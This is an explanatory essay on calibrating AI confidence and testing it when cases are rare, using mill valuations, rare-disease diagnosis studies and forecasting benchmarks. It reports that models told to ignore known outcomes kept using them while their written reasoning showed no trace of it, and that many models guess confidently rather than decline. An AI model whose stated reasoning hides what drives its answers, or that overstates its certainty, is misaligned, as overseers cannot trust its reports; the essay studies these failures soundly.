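An insurer whose AI system can't distinguish a 1 percent chance of a flood from a 0.1 percent chance might prefer that it give no figure. Under selective prediction, a system answers only when its confidence is high enough and declines the other cases. This can work well when the system is usually right and has lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. When cases are rare, the system may produce too few right answers to select.

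### A ceiling that recalibration can't raise

Suppose a lender counts a valuation as right if the mill sells for within 2 percent of it. Two of the ten valuations met that standard. If the model had valued only five of the mills, at most two of the five valuations (40 percent) could have been right, even if its confidence had perfectly identified the most accurate ones.

Write p for the share of all cases on which the model's answer is right, and c for the share of cases it answers. Out of N cases, it has pN right answers to give, and it gives cN answers in total. It can't give more right answers than it has, so

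accuracy on the answered cases ≤ p/c

with a maximum of 100 percent. A lender who wants 90 percent accuracy while answering half the cases therefore needs a model that is right on at least 45 percent of them.

Recalibration changes the confidence attached to an answer but not the answer, so it doesn't change p or the ceiling. The lender can raise the ceiling by finding a more accurate model, answering fewer cases or accepting a looser standard. Six of the ten valuations were within 10 percent of the price, so if that is the standard, the ceiling for five mills is 100 percent.

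### Two thousand patients, sorted by rarity

In August 2026, *One Score, Two Decisions* applied this test to medical diagnosis. The researchers drew 2,000 patient records from a collection of 10,374 and sorted them by how common the confirmed disease was. In 939 of them, the disease was ultra-rare, affecting fewer than one person in 100,000. Each model received a list of the patient's findings, such as seizures or short stature, and returned up to five possible diseases with its confidence in each.

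The table shows, as percentages, how often the first disease named was correct and the resulting ceiling if a model answers only a tenth of the ultra-rare cases.

| Models | Less rare diseases | Ultra-rare diseases | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight small open models | 7.2 to 40.6 | 0.7 to 4.6 | 7 to 46 |
| Five medical models | 35.6 to 46.9 | 3.6 to 7.6 | 36 to 76 |
| Three DeepSeek-V4 configurations | 40.5 to 49.5 | 15.8 to 22.4 | 100 |

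None of the eight small models, which a hospital could run on its own computers, could be right on half of the ultra-rare cases it answered, however good its confidence estimates were. Two of the medical models and all three configurations of DeepSeek-V4, which the study treats as frontier models, could in principle reach that level. The 22.4 percent figure slightly overstates accuracy, because the configuration that produced it returned answers for only 849 of the 939 patients, and the missing cases were harder. Counting those cases as wrong would lower the figure to about 20 percent.

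The drop in accuracy from less rare to ultra-rare diseases also depends on how one averages, because a single well-known disease, neurofibromatosis type 1, accounts for about a third of the less rare cases. The small models' accuracy drops by a factor of about 9 to 25 when every case has equal weight, but by a factor of 2 to 6 when every disease does. Their accuracy on ultra-rare diseases is below 5 percent either way.

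Qwen2.5-VL-32B, one of the small models, shows that a system can rank its answers well by confidence and still be too inaccurate to rely on. Its calibration error rose from 42 points on the less rare diseases to 73 points on the ultra-rare ones. Yet when comparing a right and a wrong answer about ultra-rare diseases, it gave the right one higher confidence about 90 percent of the time. Recalibration could have lowered its stated confidence to a realistic level, which would have warned doctors not to rely on it, but would not have produced more correct diagnoses. Only 4.3 percent of its answers were correct, so even if it had answered just a tenth of the cases, at most 43 percent of those answers could have been right.

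A high ceiling doesn't ensure high accuracy either. Llama-3.1-8B was right on 4.6 percent of ultra-rare cases, so its ceiling when answering only 2 or 3 percent of them was 100 percent, but it was right on only about 11 percent of those. The three DeepSeek configurations did much better, getting 69 to 79 percent right on the tenth of cases they were most confident about, if ties in confidence were broken in their favour. With ties broken at random, only one of them reached 50 percent.

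Even a system that seems to pass is hard to certify. The researchers estimate that guaranteeing 80 percent accuracy on the tenth of cases the system answers would require about 26,600 patients with ultra-rare conditions, but the whole collection contains 4,780.

### Is the first answer right, or is the answer missing?

A system that ranks candidates can decline for two different reasons. It may doubt its first choice, or it may doubt that the true answer is on the list at all. Systems often use the top candidate's score for both decisions, but that score mixes two things. Write b for the part that all candidates for a patient share, which might be high simply because the patient has a long record, and r for the part specific to each candidate. The gap between the top two candidates is

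(b + r₁) − (b + r₂) = r₁ − r₂

Suppose the top two diseases score 90 and 88 for Anna, 60 and 45 for Ben, and 20 and 5 for Clara. Anna has the highest top score, but two diseases fit her almost equally well. Ben's top diagnosis is a safer choice because it scores well above the second. Clara's gap is as large as Ben's, but all her scores are low, perhaps because her disease isn't on the list. The gap alone can't distinguish Ben from Clara because it doesn't show how high the scores are.

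*One Score, Two Decisions* tested the gap on Exomiser, a program clinicians use to rank genes that might explain a patient's findings. Exomiser ranked the right gene first for 13.3 percent of the ultra-rare patients, and for 29.0 percent of the tenth of those patients with the largest gaps. The top score was useless for picking out patients whose rankings were more likely to be right, because 228 patients tied for the highest value.

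The researchers couldn't test the other decision on the patient records, because the right diagnosis was always among the candidates. They therefore used a search program that ranks scientific abstracts by relevance to a claim, and hid abstracts so that some claims had no relevant ones left. They measured how often each signal ranked a good case above a bad one. Chance would give 50 percent. For judging whether the first abstract was relevant, the gap reached 84 percent and the top score 76 percent. For judging whether any relevant abstract remained, the gap reached only 65 to 70 percent, the worst of the three signals tested.

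Researchers have proved that a system's scores can't show which of two signals for declining will work better unless the correct answers are known. Somebody has to test both signals on cases with known outcomes, which are scarce when the cases are unusual. A model that sorts buildings into types could give a mill a much higher score for "country house" than for "warehouse" and still fail to detect that "mill" is missing from its list.

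### Training confidence to follow the evidence

A system may also need to decline because the file is thin, even if it would do well with a full one. The coin experiments showed that models often give evidence in their prompts the wrong weight. In October 2026, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, introduced a training method that shows a model the same problem with different pieces of evidence:

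1. Divide the evidence for each problem into parts, such as a patient's history, physical examination, imaging and other tests. Make several versions of the problem, each with a different selection of parts.
2. Have an unchanged model answer each version ten times. The share of right answers is the target for that version.
3. Ask a copy of the model whether it has enough information, with two options: answer now or seek more. Its confidence is the probability it gives to answering, before it has produced any answer.
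4. Train the copy with the log score so that its confidence approaches the target. Because the log score is proper, the best confidence to give is the true success rate, even though ten answers only estimate that rate roughly.

Li and colleagues set two criteria. Confidence should meet the ordinary standard of calibration across all the versions, and when the evidence changes, confidence should change by as much as the success rate does.

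A model can meet the first criterion while ignoring its evidence. Suppose that it values mills correctly 20 percent of the time from the sales listing alone and 80 percent of the time with a surveyor's report. If half the files contain a report and the model always states 50 percent confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on average. But an owner would never learn from its confidence that a report was worth commissioning. Li and colleagues prove that the average squared error splits into two parts, which for one problem are

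(average confidence − average success)² + average of (change in confidence − change in success)²

where each change is measured from the problem's own average. For the mill, the first part is zero and the second is 0.3², or 0.09. Only a model that responds to the evidence can reduce the second part.

The tests used emergency admissions for four abdominal diseases (MIMIC), cases from the American medical licensing exam (MedQA) and questions that take three steps to answer from Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue). With three Qwen models and Kimi K2.6, training lowered the Brier score by 20 to 60 percent. It also did 5 to 28 percent better than rescaling the untrained confidence to fit the same success rates. The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, when a model answered only the cases it was most confident about.

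| Share answered | MIMIC, untrained | MIMIC, trained | MedQA, untrained | MedQA, trained | MuSiQue, untrained | MuSiQue, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 97.2 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 99.1 | 55.2 | 68.9 |
| 30 percent | 93.4 | 98.5 | 77.8 | 84.2 | 45.3 | 56.2 |
| 50 percent | 89.9 | 95.5 | 65.4 | 74.0 | 39.4 | 42.6 |

On MuSiQue, the two smallest Qwen models were right on a quarter of these versions, so neither could exceed 50 percent accuracy when answering half of them.

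Some MuSiQue questions form a chain, in which each step needs the answer to the one before. With the paragraphs for the first two steps but not the last, an untrained model had 71 percent confidence that it could answer, though it succeeded only 6 percent of the time. Training reduced its confidence to 16 percent. A medical example concerns a two-day-old boy with Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells:

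| Evidence | Right answers out of ten | Confidence before training, percent | Confidence after training, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 2 | 96 | 50 |
| History and examination | 4 | 99 | 47 |
| History and X-ray | 4 | 99 | 51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 10 | 100 | 97 |

The trained model correctly identified that the biopsy, but not the X-ray, settled the diagnosis. Its confidence was still 30 points too high when it had only the patient's history.

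None of the diagnoses in the MedQA test appeared in training, which is encouraging for unusual cases. But moving to a different kind of case was harder. Qwen3.5-9B's Brier score on MIMIC worsened from 0.124 to 0.167 when it was trained on MedQA instead of MIMIC, although it became better at ranking its answers. Training also requires known outcomes, and Li and colleagues used 140 to 200 problems from each source. A lender could train the model on chapels and farmhouses, but would need to check its confidence on mills before relying on it.

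### How often current models guess

Many current models guess when they don't know the answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on a broad range of topics. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model fails to answer correctly. The rest are mostly questions the model declines.

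Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives rates of 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) added 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the test in October by removing questions that had become too easy and correcting ambiguous ones, so these rates aren't directly comparable with earlier ones.

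The overall score is roughly the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so we can work out what three of the models did with all the questions.

| Model | Right, percent | Wrong, percent | Declined, percent | Right when it answered, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 96 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 93 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 79 |

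Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers but also more than three times as many wrong ones as Carbon. Its problem is choosing when to answer. The ceiling doesn't explain its errors, because a model that knows 65 percent of the answers could avoid every error by declining the other 35 percent.

A model that declined every question would have a guessing rate of zero, so a low rate isn't a sign of knowledge. On an earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis found the lowest rate, 1 percent, in a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The test's questions also have settled answers, so the rates don't show how often the same models would decline to value a mill that has no established price.

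Test scoring may encourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a test with no penalty for wrong answers rewards models, and the laboratories that train them, for attempting every question. AA-Omniscience subtracts a point for a wrong answer and nothing for declining, so answering raises a model's expected score whenever the model is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Outside a test, the right threshold depends on the consequences of each outcome.

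### The price of no answer

Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs L and declining costs D. A system with probability q of being right should answer if

q > (L − D)/(1 + L)

Suppose a correct diagnosis scores 1, a wrong one scores −9, and declining scores 0. The system should then answer only if it is more than 90 percent likely to be right. If declining scores −4, because the patient has no other specialist to turn to, the threshold falls to 50 percent. The greater need for help in rare cases is therefore a good reason to accept less certain answers, but only up to a point. A model with a 4 percent chance of being right should answer only if declining scores below −8.6, which is almost as bad as a wrong diagnosis.

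Average results don't show who goes without an answer when a system declines. Suppose a lender's system values 90 ordinary houses and 10 odd buildings, with the bell-curve errors assumed earlier. About 91 percent of all valuations would fall within 10 percent of the price. If the system declined all ten odd buildings, that share would rise to 95 percent of the valuations it gave, and it would still answer 90 percent of requests. The lender might call this an improvement, even though no owner of an odd building would get a valuation.

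*One Score, Two Decisions* found a similar pattern with a simple program that compares patients' findings with published disease profiles. The researchers used the gap between the top two candidates to decide when to mark a diagnosis as reliable. None of the 217 patients with one or two recorded findings received that mark, while about a quarter of those with more than fifteen did. Yet the program was right for 19.4 percent of the patients with one or two findings, slightly less often than for those with eight to eleven (24.0 percent). The rule would therefore exclude many patients at their first appointment, when doctors have recorded little.

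Declining can also mislead. In 2025 work by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in the same study, clinicians missed more diagnoses when a model withheld its output than when they had no model. They apparently took the missing output as a sign that nothing was wrong. A system that declines should therefore explain that it could not judge the case. But answering has risks too. At one setting the researchers tested, about three in ten patients with a marked diagnosis would have received a wrong one, which could lead to needless tests for them and their relatives.

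### More evidence, a list or a wide range

Asking for more evidence is the best alternative when the decision can wait and someone can obtain the missing information. A biopsy settled the boy's diagnosis, and a surveyor's report might help nearly as much with the mill. However, Li and colleagues' method only estimates whether the evidence so far is enough. It doesn't identify which test to order, and the wrong test would cost money without helping. Li and colleagues also prepared all the evidence in advance, so they haven't shown how well the method works when a model has to gather it step by step.

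When a doctor must act now, a list of possible diagnoses is often better than no answer. A list also raises the ceiling on accuracy, because p becomes the share of cases in which the right answer appears anywhere on it. When the small models listed five diseases instead of one, their success rates on ultra-rare cases rose from 0.7–4.6 percent to 2.2–8.4 percent. The ceiling then ruled out 50 percent accuracy on the answered tenth for only four of the eight models. But even the best DeepSeek configuration included the right disease in only 26.6 percent of its lists, so a doctor who investigated nothing else would usually miss it. *One Score, Two Decisions* recommends showing the list for every patient and marking the first diagnosis only when the gap is large. Doctors would then still get whatever help the list can give, though they might read too much into a missing mark.

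For a price, the natural alternative to declining is a wide range. Based on the ten sales, the mill's 90 percent range was 552,000 to 1,048,000 euros. A 95 percent range would be infinite, which amounts to declining. Whether the 90 percent range is useful depends on the decision. It is narrow enough for an owner who wants to borrow 300,000 euros against the mill, because every price in it would cover the loan. But some prices in it would not cover a loan of 700,000 euros, so the system should decline to endorse that loan and ask for the surveyor's report.

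## How can calibration be tested when every case happens once?

One sale of a mill can't show whether a model's 90 percent ranges contain the outcome 90 percent of the time. But the same model may also have estimated a repair bill, the resale value of a barge and the length of a court case. A tester can pool these judgments because each has a stated probability. If the model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of its 90 percent ranges will contain the outcome, even if every range concerns a different kind of thing.

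For yes-or-no forecasts, the tester can use Höltgen's definition and compare the sum of the stated probabilities, p, with the number of events that happen. The two can differ by chance even when the forecasts are well calibrated. If the events are independent, the variance of the number that happen is the sum of p(1 − p). For example, if a model gives each of 20 independent events a 40 percent chance, about eight should happen, with a standard deviation of 2.2. For forecasts that give a full distribution, the usual test is to find each outcome's percentile within its own forecast and check whether the percentiles are evenly spread. This also works for unlike cases, such as a mill's price and a repair bill, because percentiles put their outcomes on the same scale.

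*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) pooled 1,000 questions about figures in the news, such as the year's silver shortage or the death toll of an air crash. Eleven models, which could search a collection of articles, gave ranges meant to have a 90 percent chance of containing the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ranges contained 79.1 percent of the answers, GPT-5.4's 75.3 percent and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5 percent. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of these percentages is less than 2 points, so the models were clearly overconfident.

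### How often twenty cases expose a fault

A lender is more likely to have 20 resolved judgments than 1,000. Well-calibrated 90 percent ranges would miss two outcomes out of 20 on average, and would miss five or more only 4 percent of the time. The lender might therefore treat five or more misses as evidence that the ranges are too narrow. But a model whose ranges cover only 75 percent of outcomes, and so miss two and a half times as often as they should, would still pass this test 41 percent of the time.

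The table gives the percent chance of detecting ranges that are too narrow. The number of misses required to reject a set of ranges keeps the chance of wrongly rejecting well-calibrated ones below 5 percent.

| Cases | Misses required | True coverage 85 percent | True coverage 80 percent | True coverage 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 17 | 37 | 59 |
| 50 | 10 | 21 | 56 | 84 |
| 100 | 16 | 43 | 87 | 99 |
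| 200 | 28 | 68 | 99 | over 99 |

GPT-5.4's coverage on the news questions was close to the value in the last column, so a test on 20 of them would have failed to detect its overconfidence about four times in ten. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of calibration. A model with four misses in 20 would pass, but that result is compatible with a true coverage anywhere from 56 to 94 percent.

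These calculations assume that the cases are independent. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether language models can predict the range in which an algorithm's average performance will fall. Its 1,664 comparisons, 208 for each of eight models, come from only 13 datasets. If hits and misses within a dataset had a correlation of 0.5, each model's 208 comparisons would be worth about 24 independent ones. Mill sales from a single boom are not independent either.

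### What pooling hides

Suppose a model assigns 80 percent confidence to each of 50 claims about asset prices and 50 claims about events. If 35 of the asset claims and 45 of the event claims come true, the model is right on 80 of the 100 and looks perfectly calibrated, although it was 10 points overconfident about assets and 10 points underconfident about events. Checking the two groups separately would reveal this pattern but not prove that the model is miscalibrated, because a well-calibrated model would get 35 or fewer of 50 claims right about 6 percent of the time, and 45 or more right about 5 percent of the time.

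A similar split may exist between unusual and ordinary cases. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that confidence tends to be too high for cases with few close neighbours in the data and too low for cases with many. These errors can cancel out when both kinds of case have the same stated confidence, so Xiong's team groups cases by their distance from their ten nearest neighbours as well as by confidence. This is the right check for an odd building, but it leaves fewer cases in each group, and the tester needs the data that describe each case.

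Qin and Andriushchenko also found large differences within their pool. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 percent of answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65 percent of answers above 100,000. Sorting by the true answer probably exaggerates this difference, because an unexpectedly high outcome is more likely both to fall in a high group and to lie outside the model's range. Sorting by the middle of the model's range would avoid this.

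### Calibration error in small samples

Many studies report the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With the answers sorted into bins by stated confidence, such as 50 to 60 percent and 60 to 70 percent, the formula is

ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |share right in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. The formula uses the absolute value of each gap, which inflates the result in small samples. If a perfectly calibrated model is, by chance, right slightly too often in one bin and slightly too rarely in another, the two gaps add up instead of cancelling.

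The next table shows the average error, in percentage points, that a perfectly calibrated model would appear to have if its confidence were spread evenly between 50 and 100 percent and each bin held the same number of cases.

| Bins | 50 cases | 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 4.4 |

A tester who found a 12-point error with 50 cases and ten bins would therefore have no reason to think the model was miscalibrated. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) calculated how many cases it takes to tell real errors from apparent ones. With fewer than 500 cases, a test can reliably detect only errors above 10 percentage points, a figure that Lane's review repeats. Detecting a 2-point error takes more than 10,000 cases. Counting misses among 90 percent ranges takes fewer cases because it checks one confidence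 level in one direction, while calibration error adds up the noise from many levels.

The inflation is smaller when a model really is badly calibrated. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) measured a small DeepSeek model's confidence in choosing "him" or "her" in sentences about people's jobs, and compared its choices with human judgments. They drew 100 random subsets at each of several sizes from 771 cases. The average calibration error was 0.263 with 50 cases and 0.240 with 500. The inflation was only about 2 points because chance variations rarely reverse the direction of a 24-point gap, so they mostly cancel out.

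A single small sample could still be far off. The standard deviation across subsets was 0.038 with 50 cases and 0.008 with 500. The figure for 500 is too low, because subsets of that size drawn from the same 771 cases overlap heavily. Correcting for the overlap gives about 0.013.

### Better tests for few cases

The simplest improvement is to use fewer bins. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases give less biased results than bins of equal width. Their method adds bins until accuracy would fall from one bin to the next. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives an optimal number of bins mathematically. With 20 cases, the data can probably support only one or two bins, although with a single bin, overconfidence at one level can cancel underconfidence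 at another and both go undetected.

A tester can also remove the absolute value from the formula by deciding in advance whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. Gaps that arise by chance can then cancel out. *V-ECE* (2026) analyses an estimator that learns the direction of the error from separate cases. If the direction is right everywhere, the estimate has no bias. Where it is wrong, the bias depends on how miscalibrated the model is there. Someone with only 20 cases could assume that the model is overconfident throughout and subtract the share of right answers from its average confidence.

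Simulated honest forecasts provide a fair comparison for any measure, even a biased one:

1. Keep the probabilities that the model actually stated.
2. Draw an imaginary outcome for each one, so that a 70 percent forecast comes true with a probability of 70 percent.
3. Calculate the chosen measure for this imaginary record.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and see how many imaginary records look at least as bad as the real one.

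If only 200 of them do, calibrated forecasts would have produced a record this bad about 2 percent of the time. The imaginary records have the same number of cases and the same bins as the real one, so they contain the same inflation.

For the Brier score, a formula known as Spiegelhalter's z statistic replaces the simulation:

z = Σ(y − p)(1 − 2p) / √(Σ(1 − 2p)² p(1 − p))

Here y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The numerator is the total Brier score minus the score expected if the forecast probabilities are correct, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that difference. A value well above zero suggests overconfidence. Five misses among 20 ranges give a z of 2.2. The chance of a result at least that high is about 1 percent on a bell curve, but the exact chance is 4 percent, so simulation is safer with so few cases.

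A model can pass all these tests by stating the base rate every time, so the tester should also compare its score with that of a forecaster who always states the base rate. The base rate should come from earlier cases. Suppose it is 40 percent, and the model gives ten events a 60 percent chance and ten others a 20 percent chance. If six of the first group and two of the second happen, the model is perfectly calibrated and has distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Its Brier score is 0.20, against 0.24 for the base rate. But the standard error of that difference is 0.04, so 20 cases are only weak evidence that the model is better. With the same pattern, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 80 cases.

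Ranges need a different score. Qin and Andriushchenko use the Winkler interval score on a logarithmic scale, which makes silver shortages and death tolls comparable. For a 90 percent range it is

score = ln(upper limit/lower limit) + 20 × (distance outside the range)

where the distance is also measured in logarithms, and lower scores are better. The mill's range of 552,000 to 1,048,000 euros would score 0.64 if the price fell inside it and 2.6 if the mill sold for 500,000. A narrower range of 728,000 to 872,000 would score 0.18 for a price inside it, but 7.7 for a sale at 500,000. Coverage would count both misses equally. On the news questions, GPT-5.1 had slightly lower coverage than GPT-5.4 but a clearly better interval score.

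### Testing as outcomes arrive

The outcomes of one-off judgments may arrive over several years, and the lender will want to check the record before the last one is known. Repeated checks make an ordinary test unreliable. Suppose the lender recalculates after every outcome and rejects the ranges as soon as they have missed so often that well-calibrated ranges would have had less than a 5 percent chance of doing the same. By the twentieth outcome, the lender would have had about a 9 percent chance of rejecting well-calibrated ranges, and that chance keeps rising with more outcomes.

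Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, solve this problem with e-values, which work like the winnings from a bet against the forecaster. To test 90 percent ranges against the possibility that their true coverage is 75 percent, the tester starts with an imaginary 1 euro and updates it after each outcome:

- If the range misses, multiply the money by 0.25/0.10, or 2.5.
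- If the range contains the outcome, multiply it by 0.75/0.90, or 0.83.

If the ranges are calibrated, this bet makes no money on average, because 0.1 × 2.5 + 0.9 × 0.83 is about 1. The chance that the money ever reaches 20 euros is then at most 1/20, or 5 percent, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore stop and reject the ranges as soon as the money reaches 20 euros.

This protection reduces the test's power. If the fifth miss comes by the thirteenth case, the money reaches at least 22.7 euros and the ranges fail. If five misses are spread evenly over 20 cases, the money ends at only 6.3 euros, although an ordinary test planned for 20 cases would reject the ranges. If the ranges' true coverage is 75 percent, the bet takes about 35 cases on average to reach 20 euros. The bet also can't detect ranges that are too wide. To test for both faults, a tester can put half the money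 on the ranges being too narrow and half on their being too wide.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used a version that bets on the percentiles at which outcomes fall and uses earlier outcomes to choose each bet. One model's one-month forecasts of American inflation were too uncertain in the 1990s and too confident in the early 2000s. These faults cancelled out over the whole period, so a standard test did not detect them (p = 0.97). But the e-value had reached the order of 10,000 during the 1990s. It fell when the forecasts became too confident, because the method was still betting that they were too uncertain.

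Grob and colleagues had between 175 and 470 monthly forecasts for each economy, and used the first ten to train the method without betting on them. With only 20 cases, it makes more sense to choose one bet in advance. Their tests also lost power for forecasts up to a year ahead, because several forecasts were then unresolved at the same time. A lender who values ten mills before any of them sells has the same problem, since one fall in the market could push all ten sale prices outside their estimated ranges.

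### Hiding comparables on purpose

The lender doesn't have to wait for more mills to sell. A substitute experiment makes data artificially scarce for a kind of property with many known prices, such as village houses:

1. Collect several hundred sales and choose 200 of the houses as targets.
2. For each target, draw 30 comparables at random from houses sold earlier, and put them in a fixed order.
3. Ask the model for a 90 percent price range without any comparables. Use the same wording in new conversations that show the first 3, the first 10 and all 30.
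4. Save the four ranges, then reveal the target's price and record which ranges contain it.
5. Plot coverage against the number of comparables shown, and plot the typical width in the same way.

Researchers have already used parts of this design. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (2026) tracks language models' average confidence and accuracy as the number of examples in the prompt grows. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports how well conformal ranges work with 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of a calibration set. Average coverage rose and varied less with more data.

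In the experiment with houses, coverage should stay near 90 percent while the ranges narrow as the model is given more comparables. The table shows how wide the ranges should be on average, in percent either side of the centre, if prices per square metre follow a bell curve with a scatter of 14.2 percent. The first column of widths applies when this scatter is known, and the second when the model has to estimate it from the comparables.

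| Comparables shown | Scatter known | Scatter estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27.0 | 42.4 |
| 10 | 24.5 | 26.6 |
| 30 | 23.7 | 24.3 |

With no comparables, the right width depends entirely on what the model has learned elsewhere.

If coverage fell from 88 percent with 30 comparables to 78 percent with three, the model would not be widening its ranges enough when evidence is thin. Using the same targets each time makes such a drop easier to detect. Suppose 25 prices fall inside their ranges with 30 comparables but outside with three, and five do the reverse. If the number of comparables made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 3,000 experiments. The lender could use the results with ten comparables to decide how much to widen the mill's range, although the drop would not show whether thin data by itself causes overconfidence.

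### Has the model already seen the answer?

The experiment fails if the model has memorized the prices. A model trained on a property register may have been trained on the target's sale price and on the prices of the 27 hidden comparables, as well as the three in its prompt.

Telling a model to ignore outcomes it already knows doesn't solve the problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 resolved forecasting questions, some with outcomes from before the models' training data ended and some from after. The models did much better on the earlier questions, and telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 removed just 48 percent of the difference. The instruction removed 91 percent for business questions but 33 percent for politics, perhaps because political events get more coverage. More than 98 percent of the models' written reasoning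 contained no reference to later events, so reading it would not have revealed that the models were still using what they knew.

Even if the later questions were harder, that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data did not, had 0.204. On questions that neither model could have seen, GPT-5.1 did slightly better, with 0.21 against 0.23.

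Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, found a similar leak when models played survey respondents who supposedly knew nothing about an item. They compared ratings of real items with ratings of invented items matched to them. For favourable items, a difference remained even when the prompt told the model to answer as if it didn't know the item. A lender could similarly ask about each house twice, once with its real address and once with a disguised one. The disguised address should be in the same neighbourhood, because location also informs the estimate. If the model's central estimates are much closer to the sale price with the real address, the sale may have been in its training data.

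Using only houses sold after the model's training ended is safer, provided that the price was not settled earlier. Qin and Andriushchenko used questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and models whose training data ended before then. But one of their sample questions asks how much climate finance rich countries had agreed to provide each year by 2035, a figure settled in November 2024. Another asks how many people died in a June 2025 crash, and newspapers reported the death toll that month. A model can answer such questions without forecasting, so its coverage on them may overstate how well it forecasts.

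### Artificial and real scarcity

Even with 27 sales of ordinary houses hidden, the model can still estimate how much house prices vary and what affects them. The three remaining comparables are also a random selection from the target's own class, so they are exchangeable with it. Mills are scarce partly because they differ from other buildings and from one another, and the few that sell may not be typical. The model's coverage in this experiment is therefore probably better than it would be on mills.

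The lender can make the test more realistic by using the oddest houses as targets, or by asking about chapels while showing only barns and warehouses. Repeating the experiment on several unusual kinds of building would show how much the results vary between them. If coverage with ten comparables were about 80 percent for chapels, barns and warehouses, the lender would have some reason to expect a similar figure for mills. The average would be a poor guide if coverage ranged from 50 to 90 percent. The ten real mills offer only a rough check, because even well-calibrated 90 percent ranges would miss three or more of them about 7 percent of the time, and four or more about 1 percent of the time.

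### What to record

Nobody can score a judgment later unless the original report states exactly what the model predicted. For the mill, it could contain these entries:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact question | For how many euros will the mill next sell, excluding furniture and tax? |
| Comparables used | The ten earlier mill sales, with dates, valuations and prices, and any sales left out and why |
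| Range | 552,000 to 1,048,000 euros, at 90 percent, with a central estimate of 800,000 |
| Resolution rule | The price in the deed of sale. If there is no sale by the end of 2028, record "unsold" and the highest refused offer |
| Date | The day the model gave the range, with the model's version and the full prompt |

The resolution rule prevents arguments about what counts as the answer. Qin and Andriushchenko's question about the silver shortage gives 117.6 million ounces as the answer but doesn't name a source. Analysts can publish different estimates for the same year, so a narrow range might contain one and miss another. The date shows that the range came before the sale and lets a tester work out which earlier outcomes were already known. With the list of comparables, a tester can later check whether judgments based on three sales were less reliable than those based on 30.

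The lender also has to keep every report, including those for sales that fell through and valuations that proved embarrassing. Well-calibrated 90 percent ranges produce five or more misses in 20 only 4 percent of the time. If two of the five misses are removed from the files, three misses in 18 remain, and well-calibrated ranges would produce at least that many 27 percent of the time.
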